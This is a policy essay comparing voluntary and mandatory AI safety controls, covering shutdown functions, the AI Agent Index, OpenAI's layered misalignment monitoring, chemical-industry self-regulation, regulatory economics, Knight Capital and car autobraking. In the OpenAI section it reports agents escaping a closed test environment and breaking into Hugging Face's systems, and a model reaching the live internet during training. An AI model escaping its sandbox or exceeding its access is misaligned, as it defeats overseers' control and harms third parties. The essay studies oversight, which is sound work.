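| Detailed traces of the agent's actions | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only notices about usage limits | 12 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Published results of internal safety tests | 5 |
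| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The order is roughly what you would expect if companies acted in their own interest, with stop functions near the top and outside testing at the bottom. But the figures measure disclosure, and the researchers did not test the agents. A company might test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, or document a stop function that fails under load. The figure for stop functions may also be high because companies have to tell users where the stop button is but can leave test results out of the manual.

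Some of the documented stops are crude. On certain office platforms, a customer's only options are to stop all the agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An employee who wants to stop one misbehaving agent out of 50 must also interrupt the other 49, and will probably hesitate. Users of two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, could not easily intervene until the agent had finished its task.

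Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot's Breeze platform had security and privacy certifications, had undergone an outside security test, and required human approval for actions by default. But they also listed it among the four autonomous agents without a documented way to stop them. Across the index, the kinds of certificates that corporate buyers routinely request were more common than AI safety frameworks. Customer demand therefore seems to lead companies to adopt the measures that customers already know to ask for.

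Even among the 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy, only four had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found that developers published plenty about what their agents could do but much less about safety. The selection rules changed between the two editions, so comparing them can't establish whether disclosure is improving.

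Staufer and colleagues say their results suggest that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. The evidence supports a disclosure requirement more directly than a stop-button requirement, since most of the agents already had a documented stop button. Disclosure would also show whether the other agents lack a stop button or have one that isn't documented.

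### The Seoul commitments and company codes

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers of the most capable models signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it promised not to develop or deploy the model.

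By December 2025, the research organisation METR counted 12 companies that had published frontier safety policies, all of them among the 20 signatories that had promised to do so. The commitments set no penalty for failing to publish. They also let each company set its own thresholds, so a published framework shows that a company has written down a limit, but not that the limit is strict or that the company would obey it at great expense.

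In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference calls for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check, compare and track safety commitments over time. Safety frameworks written since the start of 2026 are weaker evidence of what companies do voluntarily, because California now requires large frontier developers to publish them.

Microsoft has gone further on shutdown. In September 2026 it published a draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and human control ranks above capability, autonomy and task completion. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

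The code is a good sign of what a large developer will endorse without a mandate. But it mainly governs how a model should behave, so a company that adopted only the code would still lack the separate controlling system that TS 8200 describes. Microsoft can also revise the code if obedience becomes commercially inconvenient.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own models

Monitoring is a harder test of voluntary practice than a stop button because it costs money every day. OpenAI had previously said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding-agent traffic went unmonitored, IT Brief UK reported. That figure covers only coding agents used internally, and a company can report high coverage for one activity while monitoring another much less closely. Outside reviewers later found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring coverage, and the company widened it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators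 find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI described its wider monitoring system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. It now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, as well as evaluations and internal use of its coding agent Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

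The system uses more computing power on a case as it becomes more suspicious. Simple detectors first look for patterns in the model's internal activity. A second AI model reviews the cases they flag and a random 5% of the rest, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Frontier training runs and Codex traffic go straight to this reviewer. If it finds something worrying, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened, and serious cases go to a person.

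OpenAI tested the system by replaying the record of an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew what that incident looked like.

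An incident in September is better evidence. During training, a model reached the live internet when it should not have been able to. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is a quick response for a company, but an agent taking 20 actions a second could take 21,600 actions in those 18 minutes.

Outside scrutiny probably helped here, but it is hard to say how much, because OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review and its own agents had recently caused embarrassing incidents. The reviewers also worked on terms that OpenAI had accepted. The Straits Times reported that the company received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, which the reviewers could not then disclose on their own. The reviewers had not verified the repairs.

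OpenAI also publishes reports of unexpected behaviour under a voluntary scheme. It released the first six with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Both the review and the reports give outsiders information they would otherwise lack, and no statute required either. But this evidence comes from a company that agreed to be reviewed. A developer with worse monitoring has more reason to refuse, and a voluntary scheme cannot compel it to accept review.

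### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has tried voluntary codes for much longer. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets for reducing pollution and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of King and Lenox's study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

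King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. The number of firms in the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these were large firms that owned about a third of the plants. The researchers weighted each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals, as reported in a federal register, by toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of that size and type would normally emit, so that a large pesticide factory would not look worse than a small soap factory just because of its size and products.

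The programme attracted dirtier firms, and its members improved no faster than non-members. In the direct comparison they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that membership made companies worse is weak. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. It improved faster after 1990, but the firms that sped up were mostly outside the programme.

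Members in the study may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. The codes also covered more than emissions, and later research found a better result in another area.

In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. Firms chose whether to join the self-regulation program, so the researchers accounted for this by using differences in pollution regulation, which affected that choice but not how often plants had accidents. They estimated that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100, or about 15% on the same baseline. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain.

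A plausible reason for the contrast is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas emissions mostly affect the neighbours. If that is the reason, the chemical industry's record supports the division between AI controls. Without being required to, companies should be fairly good at stopping an agent that is destroying its owner's database, and less good at detecting one that is harming strangers.

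Companies also have reputations to protect. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company harmed others in the industry more after a major crisis, and that this harm fell once the industry had formed its self-regulatory body. Companies therefore had a collective reason to support the programme. But King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see a problem without reducing the problem.

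#### Adding outside certification

From 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain third-party certification. Two studies found no clear benefit, although certification might be expected to stop companies from signing a code and ignoring it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

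Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the codes King and Lenox described specified procedures and left the results to each company, so a certifier might have confirmed every procedure at a plant whose emissions never changed. OpenAI's reviewers tested the monitoring system itself, which was more useful.

King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation. He and Lenox had used the example of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which one scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer companies to deal with, and they competed less. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.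 The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

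## How the prospect of regulation changes a company's choice

A company may change its conduct because a regulator can already punish it, as in the nuclear industry, or merely because legislators might pass a law. Simple arithmetic shows when either threat should be enough.

### One company's calculation

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build and test a proper shutdown control for its AI agent. Let *c* be the cost of the control and *b* its benefit to the company, such as fewer ruined databases. Left alone, the company adopts the control if

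*b* ≥ *c*.

If the control costs $6 million and brings the company $2 million, the company loses $4 million by adopting it. So the company doesn't adopt it, even if the control would have saved other people $50 million.

A mandate adds a penalty for refusing. If inspectors catch an offender with probability *q* and the fine is *F*, the company adopts if

*b* + *qF* ≥ *c*.

If adopting the controls costs a company $4 million and the fine for refusing is $100 million, adopting costs less on average when the chance of detection is above 4%. At 5%, refusing costs an average of $5 million, so the company adopts, but at 2% the average is only $2 million, so it refuses.

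A backstop can work before any law exists. Suppose legislators might pass a stricter rule that would cost the company *m* and bring it the same benefit *b*. If adopting the control now would remove a probability *p* of that rule, the company adopts if

*c* − *b* ≤ *p*(*m* − *b*).

Suppose *m* is $12 million, so the rule would leave the company $10 million worse off. If *p* is 0.5, waiting costs $5 million on average and adopting costs $4 million, so the company adopts. If *p* is 0.3, waiting costs $3 million on average, so the company waits.

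The threatened rule has to cost the company more than the voluntary control. If both cost $6 million, the company would adopt early only if it were certain that the rule was coming. A minister who promises that the eventual law will require no more than the voluntary standard therefore removes most of the reason to act early. The extra cost could come from a stricter control, a short deadline or outside inspections.

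The threat of regulation also depends on enforcement. The calculation assumes that the company would obey the stricter rule, but if the chance of detection were 2%, it would do better to break the rule and expect to lose $2 million. Avoiding an expected loss of at most $2 million doesn't justify spending $4 million, however likely the law is. The company would have reason to fear the full $10 million only if inspectors caught at least one offender in ten.

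Segerson and Miceli modeled this kind of bargain in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), and later economists have built on their model. Their companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), shows that a regulator and a single polluter can always find a voluntary agreement that leaves both better off. The agreement is generally stricter when a law is more likely. If the law is likely enough, the agreement can be as strict as is best for society, though it may not be.

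The polluter in their paper can choose how much to do, whereas the company above must choose all or nothing. If the company could choose among controls, a 0.3 chance of the stricter rule would still lead it to adopt any measure that costs up to $3 million more than it brings in. A weak threat of regulation may therefore produce agreement on a weak standard, which recommends controls with "should" where it ought to require them with "shall".

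### Waiting for competitors to act

Legislators usually respond to the conduct of a whole industry, so one company among many might lower the probability of the stricter rule by only 0.05 if it adopts the control. Its expected gain is then 0.05 × $10 million, or $0.5 million, far less than the $4 million it would lose by adopting. Every company can make the same calculation, so none adopts, although each would rather lose $4 million along with all the others than face an even chance of losing $10 million.

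Segerson and Miceli also found that free-riding of this kind can make an agreement less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, are more optimistic. In their example, two identical firms each emit 10 units of pollution, and a regulator wants to cut the total from 20 units to 16. If the firms miss this target, both must pay a tax of $4 on every unit they emit. A firm that joins the agreement promises to make whatever cuts are needed, and splits them equally with the other firm if it joins too.

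| A firm's profit after any tax | If the other firm takes part | If the other firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It takes part | $96 | $84 |
| It refuses | $100 | $64 |

Each firm would like the other to do the work. But if the other refuses, a firm still does better by taking part, which leaves it with $84, than by paying the tax, which leaves it with $64. In equilibrium, one firm makes the whole cut and the other free-rides. The industry meets its target, but at twice the cost of splitting the cut evenly. Each additional unit costs a firm more to cut, so one firm cutting four units loses $16, while two firms cutting two units each would lose $8 in total.

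This result does not carry over directly to shutdown controls, because one factory can cut emissions on behalf of another, but a developer can't make a competitor's agent stoppable by adding more controls to its own. The nearest equivalent is a backstop law that takes effect if too few companies adopt the standard. Suppose there are 20 large developers, and a strict law will certainly follow unless at least 18 of them meet the standard by a deadline. If 17 have already done so, the next company's choice decides whether the law comes. Adopting the standard would cost that company $4 million and the law would cost it $10 million, so it adopts.

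If only ten companies have adopted the standard, one more adopting it changes nothing. So either 18 companies or none could end up adopting it, depending on what each expects the others to do. A public count of adopters would help, as would letting companies make promises that bind only if enough others join. Even if 18 adopt it, the two holdouts remain a problem because they may well run the most dangerous agents.

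Legislators could avoid free-riding by threatening to apply the stricter rule only to companies without the control, so that each company would face the full consequence of its own choice. This would be close to a mandate with a grace period, and legislators could no longer promise, as they can with a backstop, that no law will follow if most of the industry adopts the control.

### Why a stronger threat can bring less action

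Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that, because campaigning for a law costs money, companies can head off a campaign by restraining themselves enough that it is no longer worthwhile. They test the idea on American releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases where membership rose. The measure is imperfect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and employees who dislike pollution.

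Lyon and Maxwell (2004) show in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* that a higher chance of legislation does not always bring more voluntary action. In their model, an industry first chooses how much to do voluntarily. An advocacy group then decides whether to pay for a campaign, and if it does, a bill passes with some fixed probability *s*.

Suppose the campaign would cost the group a tenth of what the bill is worth to it. The smallest voluntary step that keeps the group from campaigning, as a share of what the bill would demand, is then

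1 − 0.1/*s*.

The industry's cost rises with the square of how far it goes toward meeting the demand, so meeting four-fifths of the demand costs 64% as much as meeting all of it. If the industry does nothing, its expected cost equals the probability that the bill passes.

| Chance that the bill passes | Step that prevents a campaign | Cost of that step, as a share of the bill's cost | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
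|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33% of the demand | 11% | 15% | Takes the step |
| 50% | 80% | 64% | 50% | Nothing |
| 90% | 89% | 79% | 90% | Takes the step |

When the chance of a law is 15%, the group expects so little that a small concession satisfies it. At 90%, the industry will almost certainly have to comply anyway. In between, the group requires an expensive concession and the law is far from certain, so the industry takes the risk that the law will pass. A government that makes an unlikely law somewhat more likely could therefore get less voluntary action than before.

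The gap in the middle depends on how much campaigning costs the group. If it cost enough, the industry would always prefer to prevent the campaign. The model also treats the industry as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out free-riding. Still, it suggests that a vague warning of legislation may not achieve even part of what a firm commitment would.

### What the public loses when companies forestall a law

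Whether voluntary action weakens public protection depends on what would have happened without it. In the 15% row above, the public gets a third of the protection the bill required, while a campaign would have produced 15% of it on average. In the 90% row, the public gets 89%, slightly less than the average from a campaign. Voluntary action always provides less protection than a bill that was certain to pass.

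Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, add that a company can weaken the threat of a law. In their model, the regulator decides how hard to push for a law, and has less reason to push if the company has already acted voluntarily. Suppose a full shutdown control is worth $10 million to the public, and getting a law through with probability *p* takes staff time and political favours worth $10*p*² million. The regulator does best to push until *p* equals the public's remaining gain, in millions of dollars, divided by 20, which is 0.5 if the company has done nothing.

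The company could also offer a partial control that is worth $6 million to the public and costs the company a net $1 million. Only $4 million of public benefit would then remain to be gained, so the regulator would let *p* fall to 0.2. The company's expected loss would be $1 million plus a fifth of $10 million, or $3 million. That is less than the $4 million it would lose with the full control or the $5 million it would expect to lose by doing nothing.

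The public gets $6 million and a one-in-five chance of another $4 million, or $6.8 million on average. This is better than an even chance of the full control, but worse than the full control that the company would have accepted under the original threat. Fleckinger and Glachant similarly find that self-regulation raises welfare if the regulator can only legislate, but lowers it if the regulator also negotiates a voluntary agreement, because the company then negotiates under a weaker threat of legislation. If the regulator in their model influences how strict the law is instead of how likely it is, self-regulation doesn't affect welfare.

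Voluntary agreements fare better in other models. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* assumes that industry and environmental lobbyists compete to influence the legislature, and finds that an agreement is more efficient than the quota legislators would have set. A negotiated standard looks better when the alternative is a law that lobbyists have distorted. However, Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments turn to some agreements because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger.

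These models barely cover what happens once the threat of a law is gone. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, examined voluntary agreements in two European industries. The "shadow of hierarchy" is political scientists' term for the possibility that government will intervene. Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves, but once they had forestalled the law, they carried out their promises under only weak oversight. One industry performed better than the other because its market incentives were different.

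The adoption model gives a reason for this. Once the probability of a law has fallen to almost nothing, the company goes back to comparing *b* with *c*. This matters less for a control that the company builds once and keeps, and Lyon and Maxwell assume that nobody can undo the voluntary step. It matters more for monitoring, which the company pays for every month and can quietly reduce. A backstop for monitoring would need to stay in force after companies had met the target, with regular checks and a law that could still take effect.

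A credible threat can also fail from the start. Meyer studied intermodal transport, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and water. Companies believed the European Commission's threat to legislate, and EU institutions had a good deal of control over the private negotiations, yet the threat did not have its predicted effect. Such a failure could happen because companies free-ride or because some of them would not have minded the threatened law.

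Evidence from pollution control suggests that the threat of regulation works better than voluntary programmes. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2008) compared the two in the American metal-finishing industry. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation*, a summary of research on the same question, reports that the threat of regulation reduced emissions significantly, while voluntary commitments had little effect. A wider review, *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms' Environmental Strategies* (Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel, 2020), concludes that mandatory rules typically have a strong positive effect on environmental performance and that voluntary pressures seldom achieve much alone.

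### Real controls and paper ones

A company threatened with regulation has to persuade legislators that it has adopted the control, and persuading them may cost less than adopting it. Suppose that for $1 million the company could produce a convincing shutdown policy, some training slides and a shutdown button that does little. If nobody checks, this removes the threat just as a real control would, and costs $3 million less.

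Let *d* be the probability that someone exposes the sham, and suppose exposure restores the original 50% chance of the stricter rule. The sham's expected cost is then 1 + 5*d* million, compared with 4 million for the real control. The company builds the real control only if *d* is at least 0.6. Raising the threat of regulation without improving the checks could therefore lead companies to produce training slides instead of real controls.

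Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies follow through on promises to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, and tested which features of the legal environment were associated with better compliance after a facility had made such a promise. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to follow through.

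The result on surveillance fits the adoption model, but the result on explicit threats fits it less well. Short and Toffel suggest that companies have normative motives for regulating themselves, meaning that some think they ought to, and that enforcement can strengthen or undermine these motives. Part of the difference may also come from which facilities were threatened, since regulators probably threaten those they already distrust. Either way, a regulator can't count on self-regulation to reform the companies it worries about most, and Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary deterrence.

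In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1995) propose combining persuasion with sanctions in an "enforcement pyramid". Regulators start at the bottom with advice and warnings. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* explains that they move up to tougher responses if a company shows no willingness to comply, and come back down once it does. For a failed shutdown test, the steps might be a letter setting a retest date, a public notice, a fine, and finally an order to take the agent out of service.

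The intermediate steps make the threat more believable. If a regulator's only power is to close a service that thousands of businesses rely on, the company can guess that the regulator will rarely use it. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* argues that regulators can "speak softly" when they carry big sticks, and that a range of lesser sanctions is crucial to this. The approach fits Short and Toffel's findings fairly well, since most companies would face frequent inspections and few explicit threats. But it needs inspectors who know the companies and can tell an honest failure from a sham, whereas Segerson and Miceli's bargain needs only a believable chance of legislation.

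### Softer pressures

Governments and customers can also change a company's calculation without threatening a new shutdown law. None of the measures below is strictly a backstop. In the running example, each would have to close a $4 million gap.

| Measure | What it changes | What would close the gap | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Lowers the part of *c* spent on proof | Savings of $4 million on proof | No legal duty to prove anything |
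| Safe harbour | Lowers the cost of proving reasonable care, and expected damages | Expected savings of $4 million | Nobody sues, or the standard is poor |
| Liability | Raises *b* by the compensation avoided | Paying half of $8 million in preventable harm | Victims can't find or prove the cause |
| Insurance | Raises *b* through a lower premium | A discount of $4 million | Insurers can't recognise a good control |
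| Procurement | Raises *b* by the profit on sales otherwise lost | Contracts worth $4 million in profit | The company has other customers |

Several of these work best with a mandate. Suppose $2 million of the control's $6 million cost goes on proving compliance to the authorities, and a harmonised standard reduces this to $0.5 million. The company still wouldn't adopt the control voluntarily, since it would cost $4.5 million and bring in $2 million. But with a $100 million fine, the detection rate needed to make adoption worthwhile falls from 4% to 2.5%, so the regulator needs fewer inspections.

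The more liability a safe harbour removes, the more reason a company has to qualify for it. Some American states have based safe harbours on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves while following that framework or ISO/IEC 42001. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects a company that discovers a violation through internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

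It is too early to know whether the Texas law has changed what companies do, but the incentive it creates for shutdown controls looks weak. The highest fine for a single violation that the company can't put right is $200,000, so with a 5% chance of detection the defence is worth about $10,000 per violation on average. The law also prohibits only a fairly short list of harmful uses, which would seldom cover an agent that accidentally deletes a customer's records. A company that wanted the defence could also earn it through good risk management, without testing its stop control 300 times.

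Liability rewards results, so it suits controls that no standard yet describes well. But it may fail victims who, like the hotel with the crashed website, can't tell whose agent harmed them. If courts made the company in the example pay for only a tenth of the $8 million in harm, *b* would rise by $0.8 million and the company would not adopt. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper on networks of AI agents, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) warn that accountability becomes hard to trace when many agents contribute to an outcome. They propose four layers of defence: market design, the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and regulation.

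Insurance replaces the uncertain cost of a lawsuit with a yearly premium, which a finance department may take more seriously. An insurer that charges every customer the same premium weakens a company's incentive to install a stop control, because the company no longer pays more for going without one. An insurer that inspects controls before setting the premium acts rather like a private regulator. But it will mainly care about losses it has to cover, so insurance can't make up for weak liability law.

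Procurement can be effective even when the buyer is one of many customers. Most of the cost of a shutdown control is in design and testing, so a developer that builds one for a government contract can include it in its ordinary product at little extra cost. The developer could also switch the control off for other customers, particularly if it slows the agent down. Buyers who want those customers to benefit too could require the control in every version the developer sells.

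Regulators sometimes give lighter treatment to companies that join voluntary programmes. Innes and Sam (2008) describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track programme offered members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. These benefits make taking part less burdensome. But Short and Toffel found that close surveillance led companies to keep their commitments, so offering fewer inspections as a reward may remove the reason to keep them. Faster permits would be a safer reward.

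### When a legal floor becomes a ceiling

A common objection is that companies will treat the legal minimum as a target. If a law requires 300 shutdown trials, a developer that used to run 3,000 might stop at 300 to save money.

The adoption model partly supports the objection. A company that went beyond current practice to prevent a stricter law has less reason to do so once the law has passed and the subject seems settled. A safe harbour has a similar effect if it fully protects everyone who meets the standard, because further testing then brings no extra protection. Customers may also stop asking questions when every supplier has the same certificate. A developer may hide how well its control works for fear that the regulator will make that level of performance the next minimum.

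But a company that runs 3,000 trials because its own customers need them still has that reason after the law passes. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* also describes leaders who take self-regulation "up through new ceilings" and then pull laggards up towards their standards. To encourage this, it pairs the pyramid of sanctions with a pyramid of supports, which rewards companies' strengths and helps them build on those strengths. Leaders also have a selfish motive to help, because a stricter minimum raises their competitors' costs more than their own.

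Even if every leader dropped to the legal minimum, the public could be safer. Suppose ten companies run equal numbers of agents. Stop controls fail 0.1% of the time at two of them and 10% of the time at the other eight, for an average of about 8%. A law that brought all ten to exactly 1% would cut failures by about seven-eighths. The objection is stronger when laggards are rare. With nine leaders and one laggard, the average is already 1.09%, so the same law would barely reduce failures, and one that brought all ten to 2% would nearly double them.

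Findings by Aragón-Correa and colleagues suggest that mandatory rules usually raise performance overall, at least for pollution. Some leaders may still do less under such rules, but this probably doesn't usually cancel the gains from other companies. A shutdown law could also give leaders a reason to stay ahead if it required each company's measured failure rate to be published. A bank choosing between two certified agents could then see that one fails to stop ten times as often as the other.

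## Shutdown and safety-stop rules in trading, cars and table saws

Stockbrokers, carmakers and table saw makers have all faced the choice in the adoption model with real money at stake. Each industry had access to a control that could stop a program or machine before it did much damage, but the mix of voluntary standards and law differed between industries.

### Trading

A trading program can send thousands of orders to an exchange before anyone notices a mistake. Brokers use two main controls against this. Pre-trade checks examine each order before it leaves the firm and block any that are too large, look like duplicates, or would take the firm past its capital limit. A kill function cancels orders waiting at the exchange. The checks work like a blade guard and the kill function like an emergency stop, which makes trading the closest precedent for a software kill switch.

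A firm can cancel an order only until somebody accepts it. After that it is a trade, and the firm owns the shares. Unless the firm also stops the trading program, new orders will replace the cancelled ones.

Voluntary standards came first. In April 2010 the Futures Industry Association, a trade body, recommended a set of controls that included a kill button, but firms faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. Meanwhile, some stockbrokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's checks. The research firm Aite Group estimated in 2009 that this "naked access" accounted for 38% of US share trading. Many of those customers probably had their own checks, but the broker couldn't be sure.

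The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in November 2010. A broker with access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. The broker must review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The first requirements took effect in July 2011.

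#### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, whose trading made up about a tenth of the volume in listed US shares, had been under the rule for a year when its order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out what went wrong. (Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.)

The router split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders. Knight was installing new code on the router's eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still held code Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders reactivated it. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter the old code used to detect when a parent order was complete, and had not retested the code since. The server therefore kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

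The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had controls, but they checked orders before the router, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those going in. The unwanted shares built up in an account whose $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. When the market opened, senior staff saw the holdings growing on a monitoring program that gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the opening, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails naming the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

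Staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old code on those servers too. ISO 13850 is meant to prevent this situation by having the designer think through the stop in advance. One of Knight's trading groups already had automatic stops for certain strategies if they lost too much money, but Knight hadn't put one on the router.

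Knight's compliance reviews missed the gap because they started from the controls the company already had. In the first review, Knight listed those controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that it met the rule, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. When a different system lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on test data, Knight repaired that system but did not investigate further. The chief executive's 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice this drafting mistake.

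Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was under 3% of what the accident had already cost the company. Knight had both a legal duty and an enormous financial motive to prevent the accident, but it happened anyway. Deliberately feeding the router a fault and timing the stop would probably have exposed the problem, but the rule left Knight to decide how to review its own controls.

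#### The European kill function

European law is more specific about stopping. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. They must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets them stop one faulty program and leave the rest running. Some of the office platforms in the AI Agent Index could not do this.

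The rule specifies the result and leaves the design open. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) clarified that firms do not have to connect their systems so that a single button can cancel everything. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. At its average rate, Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades before such an alert arrived, compared with the 4 million it made.

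Article 12 alone would have helped Knight much less. Knight's problem was mostly trades that had already gone through, and cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed those trades or stopped the router from sending more orders.

Exchanges also have a kill function. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks because its own systems can't, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. This backup is useful because a firm in trouble may be unable to use its own kill function. AI agents that work across many websites usually have no equivalent of the exchange, though a cloud company that hosts an agent could fill part of that role.

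Adoption in trading is close to complete on paper, because firms can't legally trade this way without the controls. But this only counts firms that are legally required to have the controls, and it would have included Knight. A single disaster can't show that the Market Access Rule failed, because bad orders that the checks block don't make the news. Brokers have also had strong reasons of their own to improve their controls since Knight lost $460 million in one morning.

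### Cars

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or both to detect an imminent collision, and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't.

The voluntary standard was a 2016 pledge by 20 carmakers to fit the system to at least 95% of the light vehicles they made for the US market by the production year ending in August 2023. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, brokered the pledge together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. Manufacturers reported their own progress, and IIHS published the figures for each company.

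The pledge set a low performance standard. A system qualified if it slowed the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). A car that hit the obstacle at 15 mph in the 25 mph test could therefore pass.

#### Adoption with and without a pledge

PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, published *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), which gives yearly figures for nine manufacturers that together have about 80% of the US market. Of the four features below, the pledge covered only the first.

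| Model year | Automatic emergency braking | Lane departure warning | Lane keeping assistance | Blind spot warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4% | 13% | 1% | 25% |
| 2016 | 9% | 16% | 10% | 32% |
| 2017 | 25% | 33% | 25% | 38% |
| 2018 | 39% | 48% | 37% | 44% |
| 2019 | 56% | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| 2020 | 71% | 73% | 62% | 61% |
| 2021 | 80% | 79% | 69% | 66% |
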